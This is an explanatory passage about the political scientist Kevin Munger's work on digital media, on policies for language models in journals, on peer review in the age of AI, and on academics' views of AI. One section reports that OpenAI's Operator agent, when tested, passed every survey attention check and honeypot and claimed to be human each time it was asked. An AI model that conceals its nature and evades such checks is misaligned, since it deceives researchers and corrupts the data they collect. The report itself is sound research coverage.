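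His CVs give both 2020 and 2021 as the start of his role at the *Journal of Quantitative Description: Digital Media* (JQD:DM). Hargittai (2020) announced the journal in *We're starting a new journal!* on October 8, 2020, and its first volume is dated April 26, 2021. He was therefore a co-founder in 2020, and the journal began publishing in 2021.

The three editors explained their aims in an essay in the first volume, *A Modest Proposal to Disrupt Academic Publishing*. Nieman Lab's *No explaining allowed!* (2021) quoted much of it. They welcomed the growing attention to causality but thought it had left too little room for research on what is happening. They also complained that scholars of digital media had followed the news from "echo chambers" to "fake news" to "radicalization", and that most journals paid too much attention to the United States and Western Europe. They objected to length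 requirements, which forced an author with one interesting finding to build an 8,000-word article around it or leave it unpublished.

JQD:DM sets no fixed length for articles and publishes no causal claims. It is free to read, charges authors nothing, and lets them keep their copyright. The University of Zurich hosts it, and the university's Digital Society Initiative co-sponsored it, according to the initiative's *Launch of the Journal of Quantitative Description*. The founders promised to charge no fees for at least two years, and *About the Journal*, on the journal's website, still lists none.

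Authors first send a letter of inquiry. In *Letters of Inquiry (LOI)*, the journal asks them to state their research question in one sentence and explain what they are describing, how they constructed the sample and how the work concerns digital media. The question itself must be about digital media, so using tweets as data is not enough. If the editors approve the letter, the author submits a full paper, which is reviewed anonymously by people who do not know who wrote it. Hinsley (2021), in *Review of inaugural issue of Journal of Quantitative Description*, reported that the editors expected to reject more work at the start than other journals do, which would save authors and reviewers time. The remaining papers might then have a better chance of acceptance.

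The DSI announced 15 articles for the launch, and Hinsley counted 18 by July 2021. The journal's page for the first volume lists 22, not counting the founding essay. The journal published a special issue with ICWSM, a computer science conference on social media, in 2024 and opened its sixth volume in January 2026.

*Cracking Open the News Feed*, an article from the first volume, is an example of the work the editors wanted. Guess, Tucker, Nagler and two colleagues used newly available Facebook data on millions of web links to describe which groups of Americans saw and shared different kinds of news. Users shared articles from credible sources more than five times as often as articles from low-credibility ones, and viewed them more than seven times as often. Misinformation was therefore a small part of the news on Facebook, although by these rounded figures low-credibility articles were shared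 somewhat more often per view than credible ones.

Older users and conservatives shared more fake news, as earlier studies had found. But the youngest users shared relatively more articles with clickbait headlines, whereas older people had chosen clickbait more often in Munger's survey experiment. Both findings may be right, because choosing a story to read is different from sharing one. The Facebook data cannot explain the difference, but they show that the survey result does not apply to sharing on Facebook.

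### A policy on language models

By 2025 the editors expected a wave of studies about large language models, and they spent the summer agreeing on standards for such studies. Munger published part of the policy, with his own explanation, in *AI as Normal Science*. The editors want descriptions of how people use language models on social platforms, at work and when making content. They also want studies of how users behave with chatbots, AI companions or writing assistants, and of what the models produce when real users make requests.

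They generally do not want studies in which researchers write their own prompts and report the answers. Munger says that if only academics will ever read a model's output, it does not interest him as digital media, however closely it resembles human writing. He compares such papers with his least favorite submissions of the previous four years, in which authors collected some tweets and ran a topic model, a program that sorts texts into themes. The program always finds themes, and the authors seldom explained why those tweets mattered.

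The editors make an exception for some audits, in which researchers systematically test a model, for example for political bias. An audit must compare several models, places or dates, and Munger most wants comparisons over time. He excludes one-off audits because of temporal validity. Even if researchers take only six months from idea to submission, a reviewer may reply that a new version of the model is better, and Munger thinks the reviewer would be right.

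This exclusion is hard to reconcile with his praise for the early Pew surveys. Researchers cannot question a model after its developer withdraws it, just as they cannot go back to 2015 to ask Americans about social media. A single audit might later become the first entry in a valuable series. The policy is easier to defend on the ground that invented prompts may not resemble what real users ask, whereas Pew knew whom its respondents represented.

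### AI agents that answer surveys

Language models also affect research that isn't about AI. Researchers who pay people to answer surveys online screen out careless respondents and automated programs with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. In a 2025 essay for the newsletter he co-edits for the American Political Science Association's experiments section, Munger warned that respondents can now use AI to get past these checks.

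His evidence comes from a report at the May 2025 meeting of the American Association for Public Opinion Research. The researchers tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use websites on a person's behalf. It answered all the most common types of survey question, passed every attention check, and got past questions designed to catch machines, including "honeypots", which human respondents normally cannot see. Its answers stayed consistent throughout an interview, and it claimed to be human every time the researchers asked whether it was an AI or a human.

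The test shows that an agent can take a survey undetected, but not how many respondents use one. Most respondents take surveys for the money, which gives them a reason to use an agent. If they do, differences in answers between versions of a question in a survey experiment may partly reflect how a language model responds to those versions.

Munger treats this as another problem of temporal validity. An attention check that worked when researchers designed a study may fail before they publish it. He recommends that political scientists openly share up-to-date measurements of how well particular checks and survey companies perform, and consider public competitions like the benchmarks that computer scientists use to compare AI systems. Jang and colleagues had used these benchmarks as an example of how measurement changes behavior, because AI companies adapt their models to do well on them. A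 public list of the checks that still work would help researchers, but it would also show anyone building a survey-taking agent which checks the agent still needs to pass.

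## Never Met a Science and his writing on AI

Munger began the newsletter Never Met a Science early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Its name is a pun on "metascience", and he describes it as a combination of metascience and media theory. His media theory draws on postwar critics of technology such as Marshall McLuhan and Ivan Illich, who he thinks understood how new media were affecting people. In December 2022 he also started writing for Crooked Timber, a long-running group blog by academics.

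### Discourse, dialogue and ChatGPT

Munger's first post there, *"The Discourse" is the Cybernetic Event Horizon of Human Freedom* (2022), came out three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and less than two months after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Many academics were leaving Twitter in protest at Musk and looking for a replacement. Munger thought Twitter had been bad for intellectual life all along, and that a copy of it without Musk would be no better.

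Munger took his argument from Vilém Flusser, a Czech-Brazilian philosopher of media. In a 1985 book, Flusser defined discourse as how people transmit information and dialogue as how they produce it. He thought a society needs a balance of the two, because dialogue gives discourse something new to pass on and discourse gives people something to talk about. He believed discourse had taken over, as it had in the late medieval Church, which sent doctrine out from the center, learned little in return, and condemned new ideas as heresy. Munger argues that modern media don't have to suppress new ideas, because people take them for noise and ignore them. Twitter users called what they read there "The Discourse", and Munger thought they mostly repeated it.

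Munger thought Twitter was making people write more like machines, and he saw language models, which were learning to write like people, as the other half of the problem. He predicted that automated text would make communication harder because readers could not tell whether a string of words had a great deal of intention behind it or almost none. A letter of recommendation, for example, used to be evidence that a professor thought a student worth an hour's work. Once a program can write the same letter in seconds, it is weaker evidence, even if the professor did write every word. Munger counted such letters among the first kinds of writing that ChatGPT undermined, along with the seminar paper and the thoughtful email after a job interview.

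He considered fighting back with slang and odd grammar that a model would not predict, but expected this to fail because companies can train the next model on the new usage. He had more hope for small groups where no algorithm ranks the posts and members can set their own rules. Since the start of the pandemic he had done most of his socializing online in such groups, in encrypted WhatsApp chats and on Discord servers funded by members' fees. He also wanted communication technology to develop more slowly, so that elections, journalism and education could keep working.

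Several readers complained that they could not follow the post. One of the clearer objections came from a commenter called Alex SL, who argued that discourse and dialogue both only pass information on, and that new information comes from observation, whether in informal trials or formal experiments. Munger replied to other parts of the comment but not to this one. It is a serious objection to Flusser's distinction, especially because Munger, who defends the distinction, runs experiments for a living. It matters less for the prediction about intention, which requires only that readers learn something from a writer's effort.

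### Chatbots that say "I"

On May 22, 2023, Munger made a concrete proposal on Crooked Timber in *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns*. He began with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google, and with a growing feeling that AI was inevitable and that nobody could do much about it. A government could at least pass a rule about a few words. The proposal also fits Munger's earlier concern with intention, since a chatbot that apologizes in the first person implies that someone feels sorry.

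The marketing author Seth Godin took up the idea the same month in *The first person* (2023), on Seth's Blog, and credited "Kevin" with pointing out how easy the regulation would be to implement. Godin thought a chatbot's use of "I" confuses or deceives people, and had already insisted that his blog's chatbot not use the word.

Other critics reached a similar view through different reasoning. In 2023, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman noticed that ChatGPT had turned down a request with "My apologies". He suggested that it should instead explain that OpenAI had designed the model not to respond to such requests. That wording would name the company responsible rather than use "I". FlowingData (2025) quoted Shneiderman from a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill. In the same article, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell agreed that making machines seem human is a bad aim.

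People usually defend chatbots' use of "I" as convenient. In The Common Reader's *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, the writer asked ChatGPT about it and was told that the first person makes conversation much easier and more natural, but still found it misleading.

A ban would also be hard to draft. People ask language models for cover letters, speeches and dialogue for novels, all of which need the word "I", so the rule would have to distinguish what a chatbot writes about itself from what it writes for somebody else. Munger was worried about the second kind of text in 2022, and the rule would still allow it. For example, a professor could still sign a machine-written recommendation.

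### "AI" or "machine learning"

For his next project on AI, Munger and his colleague Sarah Rajtmajer studied what academics think of the technology, with a grant from a Penn State center for responsible AI. Rajtmajer and her graduate students directed the research and conducted the interviews, and Munger contributed a survey experiment.

For *Social Scientists on the Role of AI in Research*, Chakravorti, Wang and colleagues (2025) emailed 8,000 researchers in six disciplines at 30 American universities picked at random from a ranking of the top 100. Half the questionnaires asked about "artificial intelligence", and the other half asked the same questions about "machine learning", the broader set of methods by which programs learn patterns from data. The team received 284 complete responses, 143 about AI and 141 about machine learning.

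| Average rating (higher means more) | Asked about machine learning | Asked about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with core concepts | 2.72 | 3.19 |
| Frequency of use in research | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| Acceptance in own research domain | 3.49 | 2.98 |
| Usefulness to researchers in own field | 3.37 | 2.95 |

Respondents knew AI better than machine learning and used it more, but they accepted it less and thought it less useful. All four differences were statistically significant, although the one for frequency of use only just reached the usual threshold. About 52 percent of those asked about machine learning reported high or very high acceptance, compared with 36 percent of those asked about AI. PhD students accepted AI more than professors of any rank did, but career stage made no significant difference to attitudes toward machine learning.

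The team assigned the wording at random, so the wording probably caused these differences among the people who answered. But the two halves of the sample were probably rating different things, rather than one technology under two names. In 15 follow-up interviews, most participants said that "AI" made them think first of language models such as ChatGPT, while they tended to describe machine learning as a method for prediction and classification.

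Fewer than 4 percent of the people emailed gave a complete response, so the averages may not represent social scientists in general. The team's conclusion that the use of AI in research had increased significantly relies on what interviewees remembered, because a survey conducted once cannot measure an increase. Munger warned that the numbers have limited temporal validity, and thought the interviews made them more valuable.

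One interview supports his 2022 prediction. A sociologist told Chakravorti and colleagues about a student who had ChatGPT write her résumé, didn't read it, and then asked for a letter of recommendation. The résumé credited her with writing papers and developing theoretical models, which she had not done. A reader would have assumed she made these claims deliberately.

### Peer review in 2027

Some survey respondents feared that AI-generated papers would flood journals. In November 2025 Munger invited editors from political science, sociology and communication to Florence to discuss how journals should respond. They came from established journals, including the *American Journal of Political Science* and *Sociological Science*, and smaller ones such as his own.

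The meeting led to a preprint in late January 2026. In *Peer Review 2027*, Munger, Bakker, Berinsky and colleagues (2026) argue that if AI takes over parts of the research process, people should put more effort into evaluating the results. They compare four possible futures, which the peer review newsletter Scalene (2026) lists by name. In "Let it Rip" nobody restricts AI, and in "Shut It Down" journals ban it. A third future reserves AI for editors and reviewers. Munger and his colleagues favor the fourth, in which authors produce more with AI and people put more work into evaluation.

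They asked of each future whether it would be desirable and whether it would last. An arrangement lasts if nobody gains by breaking it alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. In a newsletter post with the same title as the preprint, *Peer Review 2027*, Munger explains why he thinks limits on authors fail the second test, whatever their merits. An author has a reason to break a ban on AI when

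benefit of using AI > chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught

Munger argues that researchers in a competitive job market have much to gain from breaking a ban on AI and little chance of getting caught, because AI often leaves no conclusive trace, particularly in tasks such as coding. The rule against plagiarism works better because an editor can prove a violation by comparing the copied passage with the original. The same reasoning counts against letting only editors and reviewers use AI, since authors would still have to obey a ban. Munger adds that unclear rules favor the least scrupulous researchers, who may adopt the tools most heavily while others hold back.

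He therefore wants journals to allow authors to use AI, and to encourage it for certain practical tasks. Journals would then have to invest more money and prestige in reviewing, which academics now do largely as unpaid service and have strong incentives to avoid. Software could do some of the work, such as checking that an author's code reproduces the published results. Submission fees, with exemptions for those who can't afford them, would discourage people from sending in everything they can generate. A stricter option is to cap how many papers an author may submit each year. The group doesn't yet endorse a cap, though Munger thinks some version may become necessary.

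The editors also want journals to collect data on whether any of this works. Scalene lists checkboxes for authors to disclose their use of AI, regular surveys of researchers, experiments in reviewing, and figures on submissions and rejections. Munger expects any fixed set of policies to stop working as the technology changes, much as he expects findings about platforms to go out of date.

Munger's plan would limit AI use more strictly for reviewers than for authors, because he considers evaluation the most important part of the process to keep in human hands. But a tired reviewer, like an author, can save time by secretly using a language model and is hard to catch. The same issue of Scalene summarizes a study that classified about 20 percent of the 2025 reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 12 percent of those for the journal *Nature Communications* as AI-generated. Detection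 software can make mistakes, but these estimates suggest that the rule for reviewers is no more stable than the one for authors. More prestige for reviewing might help by giving reviewers a reputation to protect.

### Are researchers producing more?

The editors' proposals assume that submissions will keep rising and that AI will speed up the increase. Some evidence for this comes from a journal in another field. According to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026), submissions to *Organization Science* had risen 42 percent since ChatGPT's release in 2022, while their quality had fallen. AI may not account for all of that increase. The journal's editors did the analysis themselves, and their article, *More Versus Better* (2026), cites the Florence preprint.

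In February and March 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists. Its report, *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), found that 81 percent had used AI in their research, but only 20 percent regularly used coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own. Over the previous six months, these regular users had posted about 75 percent more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, a difference of roughly half a paper each. Anthropic found no evidence that they had submitted more new papers to journals.

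Anthropic sells Claude Code, which 86 percent of the coding-agent users reported using. It also recruited respondents for a study that offered access to its paid service. Its commercial interest could favor either finding, since higher productivity helps sell the product and a flood of submissions would bring complaints. Anthropic acknowledges that the early adopters may already have been more productive researchers, and it is running a randomized experiment to find out.

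The lack of extra submissions doesn't refute the editors. Coding agents began attracting wide attention only about two months before the survey, and a working paper can take much longer than that to reach a journal. The survey also compares averages, whereas Munger worries that a few very productive authors could overwhelm reviewers. The pressure may reach some journals later than others, since 39 percent of the economists used coding agents but only 6 percent of the communication scholars did.

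The respondents seemed to share some of the editors' concern. Seventy percent were more optimistic about AI's effect on researchers' output of publishable papers than about its effect on social science as a whole.

### What to do with the time saved

Munger turns from journals to universities in *Saving Academics from Themselves* (2026), an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. He expects universities to survive AI, as they have survived much else, but fears that many social science professors will try to ban AI unless they reform their research practices within a few years. That would make them like a dockworkers' union that keeps out better machinery to protect its members' way of life.

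He is just as critical of using AI to multiply papers. The researcher Andy Hall had claimed that Claude more or less designed and carried out a published paper in a weekend, and proposed a "100x Research Institution". Munger replies that any academic would love to produce a hundred times as much, but that the whole project would become absurd if all of them did. He cites a 1963 letter to the journal *Science* that compares facts to bricks and explanations to buildings, and describes brickmakers who became so absorbed in making bricks that they forgot what the bricks were for.

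Munger would rather see the time spent on reading. Academics have told him privately that they barely read anything, because reading doesn't count toward tenure and writing papers does. He also wants them to check the work of amateurs, who can now use AI to run analyses that once required years of training. One writer tried to estimate how many people take GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, and made several beginner's mistakes in survey methodology. The writer noticed because the answer was preposterous. Munger is concerned about errors that produce wrong but reasonable-looking answers, which a trained methodologist would be more likely to catch.

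He also tells academics to explain more in public, by talking and if necessary in short videos. He considers speech an advantage for human experts in the short run because AI still writes better than it talks. In *The YouTube Apparatus* he described creators who end up following their audiences, but he thinks most academics can avoid this because their income doesn't depend on viewers. Their security also lets them do slow work that companies and governments seldom sustain, such as asking Americans the same questions about politics for decades.

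The essay is less convincing about why academics would use the time this way. If universities still hire and promote people for papers, a researcher who uses AI to write more will do better than one who uses it to read more. Munger answers that academics are free to decide what they value in one another's work. But they would have to decide together, and *Peer Review 2027* explains why individuals break that kind of agreement. A cap on submissions would address the problem more directly, because extra papers would bring little reward.

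An essay summarized in Digital Humanities Now's *Can AI Replace Social Science Researchers?* is more pessimistic about journals. It responds to a widely read piece that accused academics of denying how well Claude Code can produce a journal article. The essayist argues that the peer-reviewed article is probably dead as the main unit of academic work. The essay blames this mostly on the metrics that have shaped the profession and on recent attacks on academia, and less on AI.

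Munger shares much of this view. He complains about the same incentives and calls the written article an outdated technology. But he and the other editors want to put more money and human effort into reviewing articles. If the essayist is right, that effort will go into a format that is losing its purpose.

### The dangers he describes

Munger's strongest warning about AI is in the comments under his first Crooked Timber post. A reader, DK2, asked why he believed machines could never imitate some part of human communication. Munger replied that he was making a moral argument, and that people should try to stop machines from reaching that point. He said everyone might eventually decide they wanted such a future, but that for now the technology was advancing too fast for anyone to deliberate about it. In the post itself, he responded to critics who worry about machines that can act in the physical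 world by saying that human freedom was already under threat.

His tone was calmer by 2025. Munger called *AI as Normal Technology* an essential contribution to a "breathless" debate. In the essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as a coming superintelligence. Munger's journal's policy on language models follows the same approach.

In the *Asterisk* essay, he considers AI that could do all of social science without people. He says it is not here yet, and that even people who expect it to arrive will need human experts to check its work along the way if the transition is to happen on human terms. None of these three pieces forecasts a catastrophe or proposes a method of technical alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), so they give no basis for assigning him a position on either.
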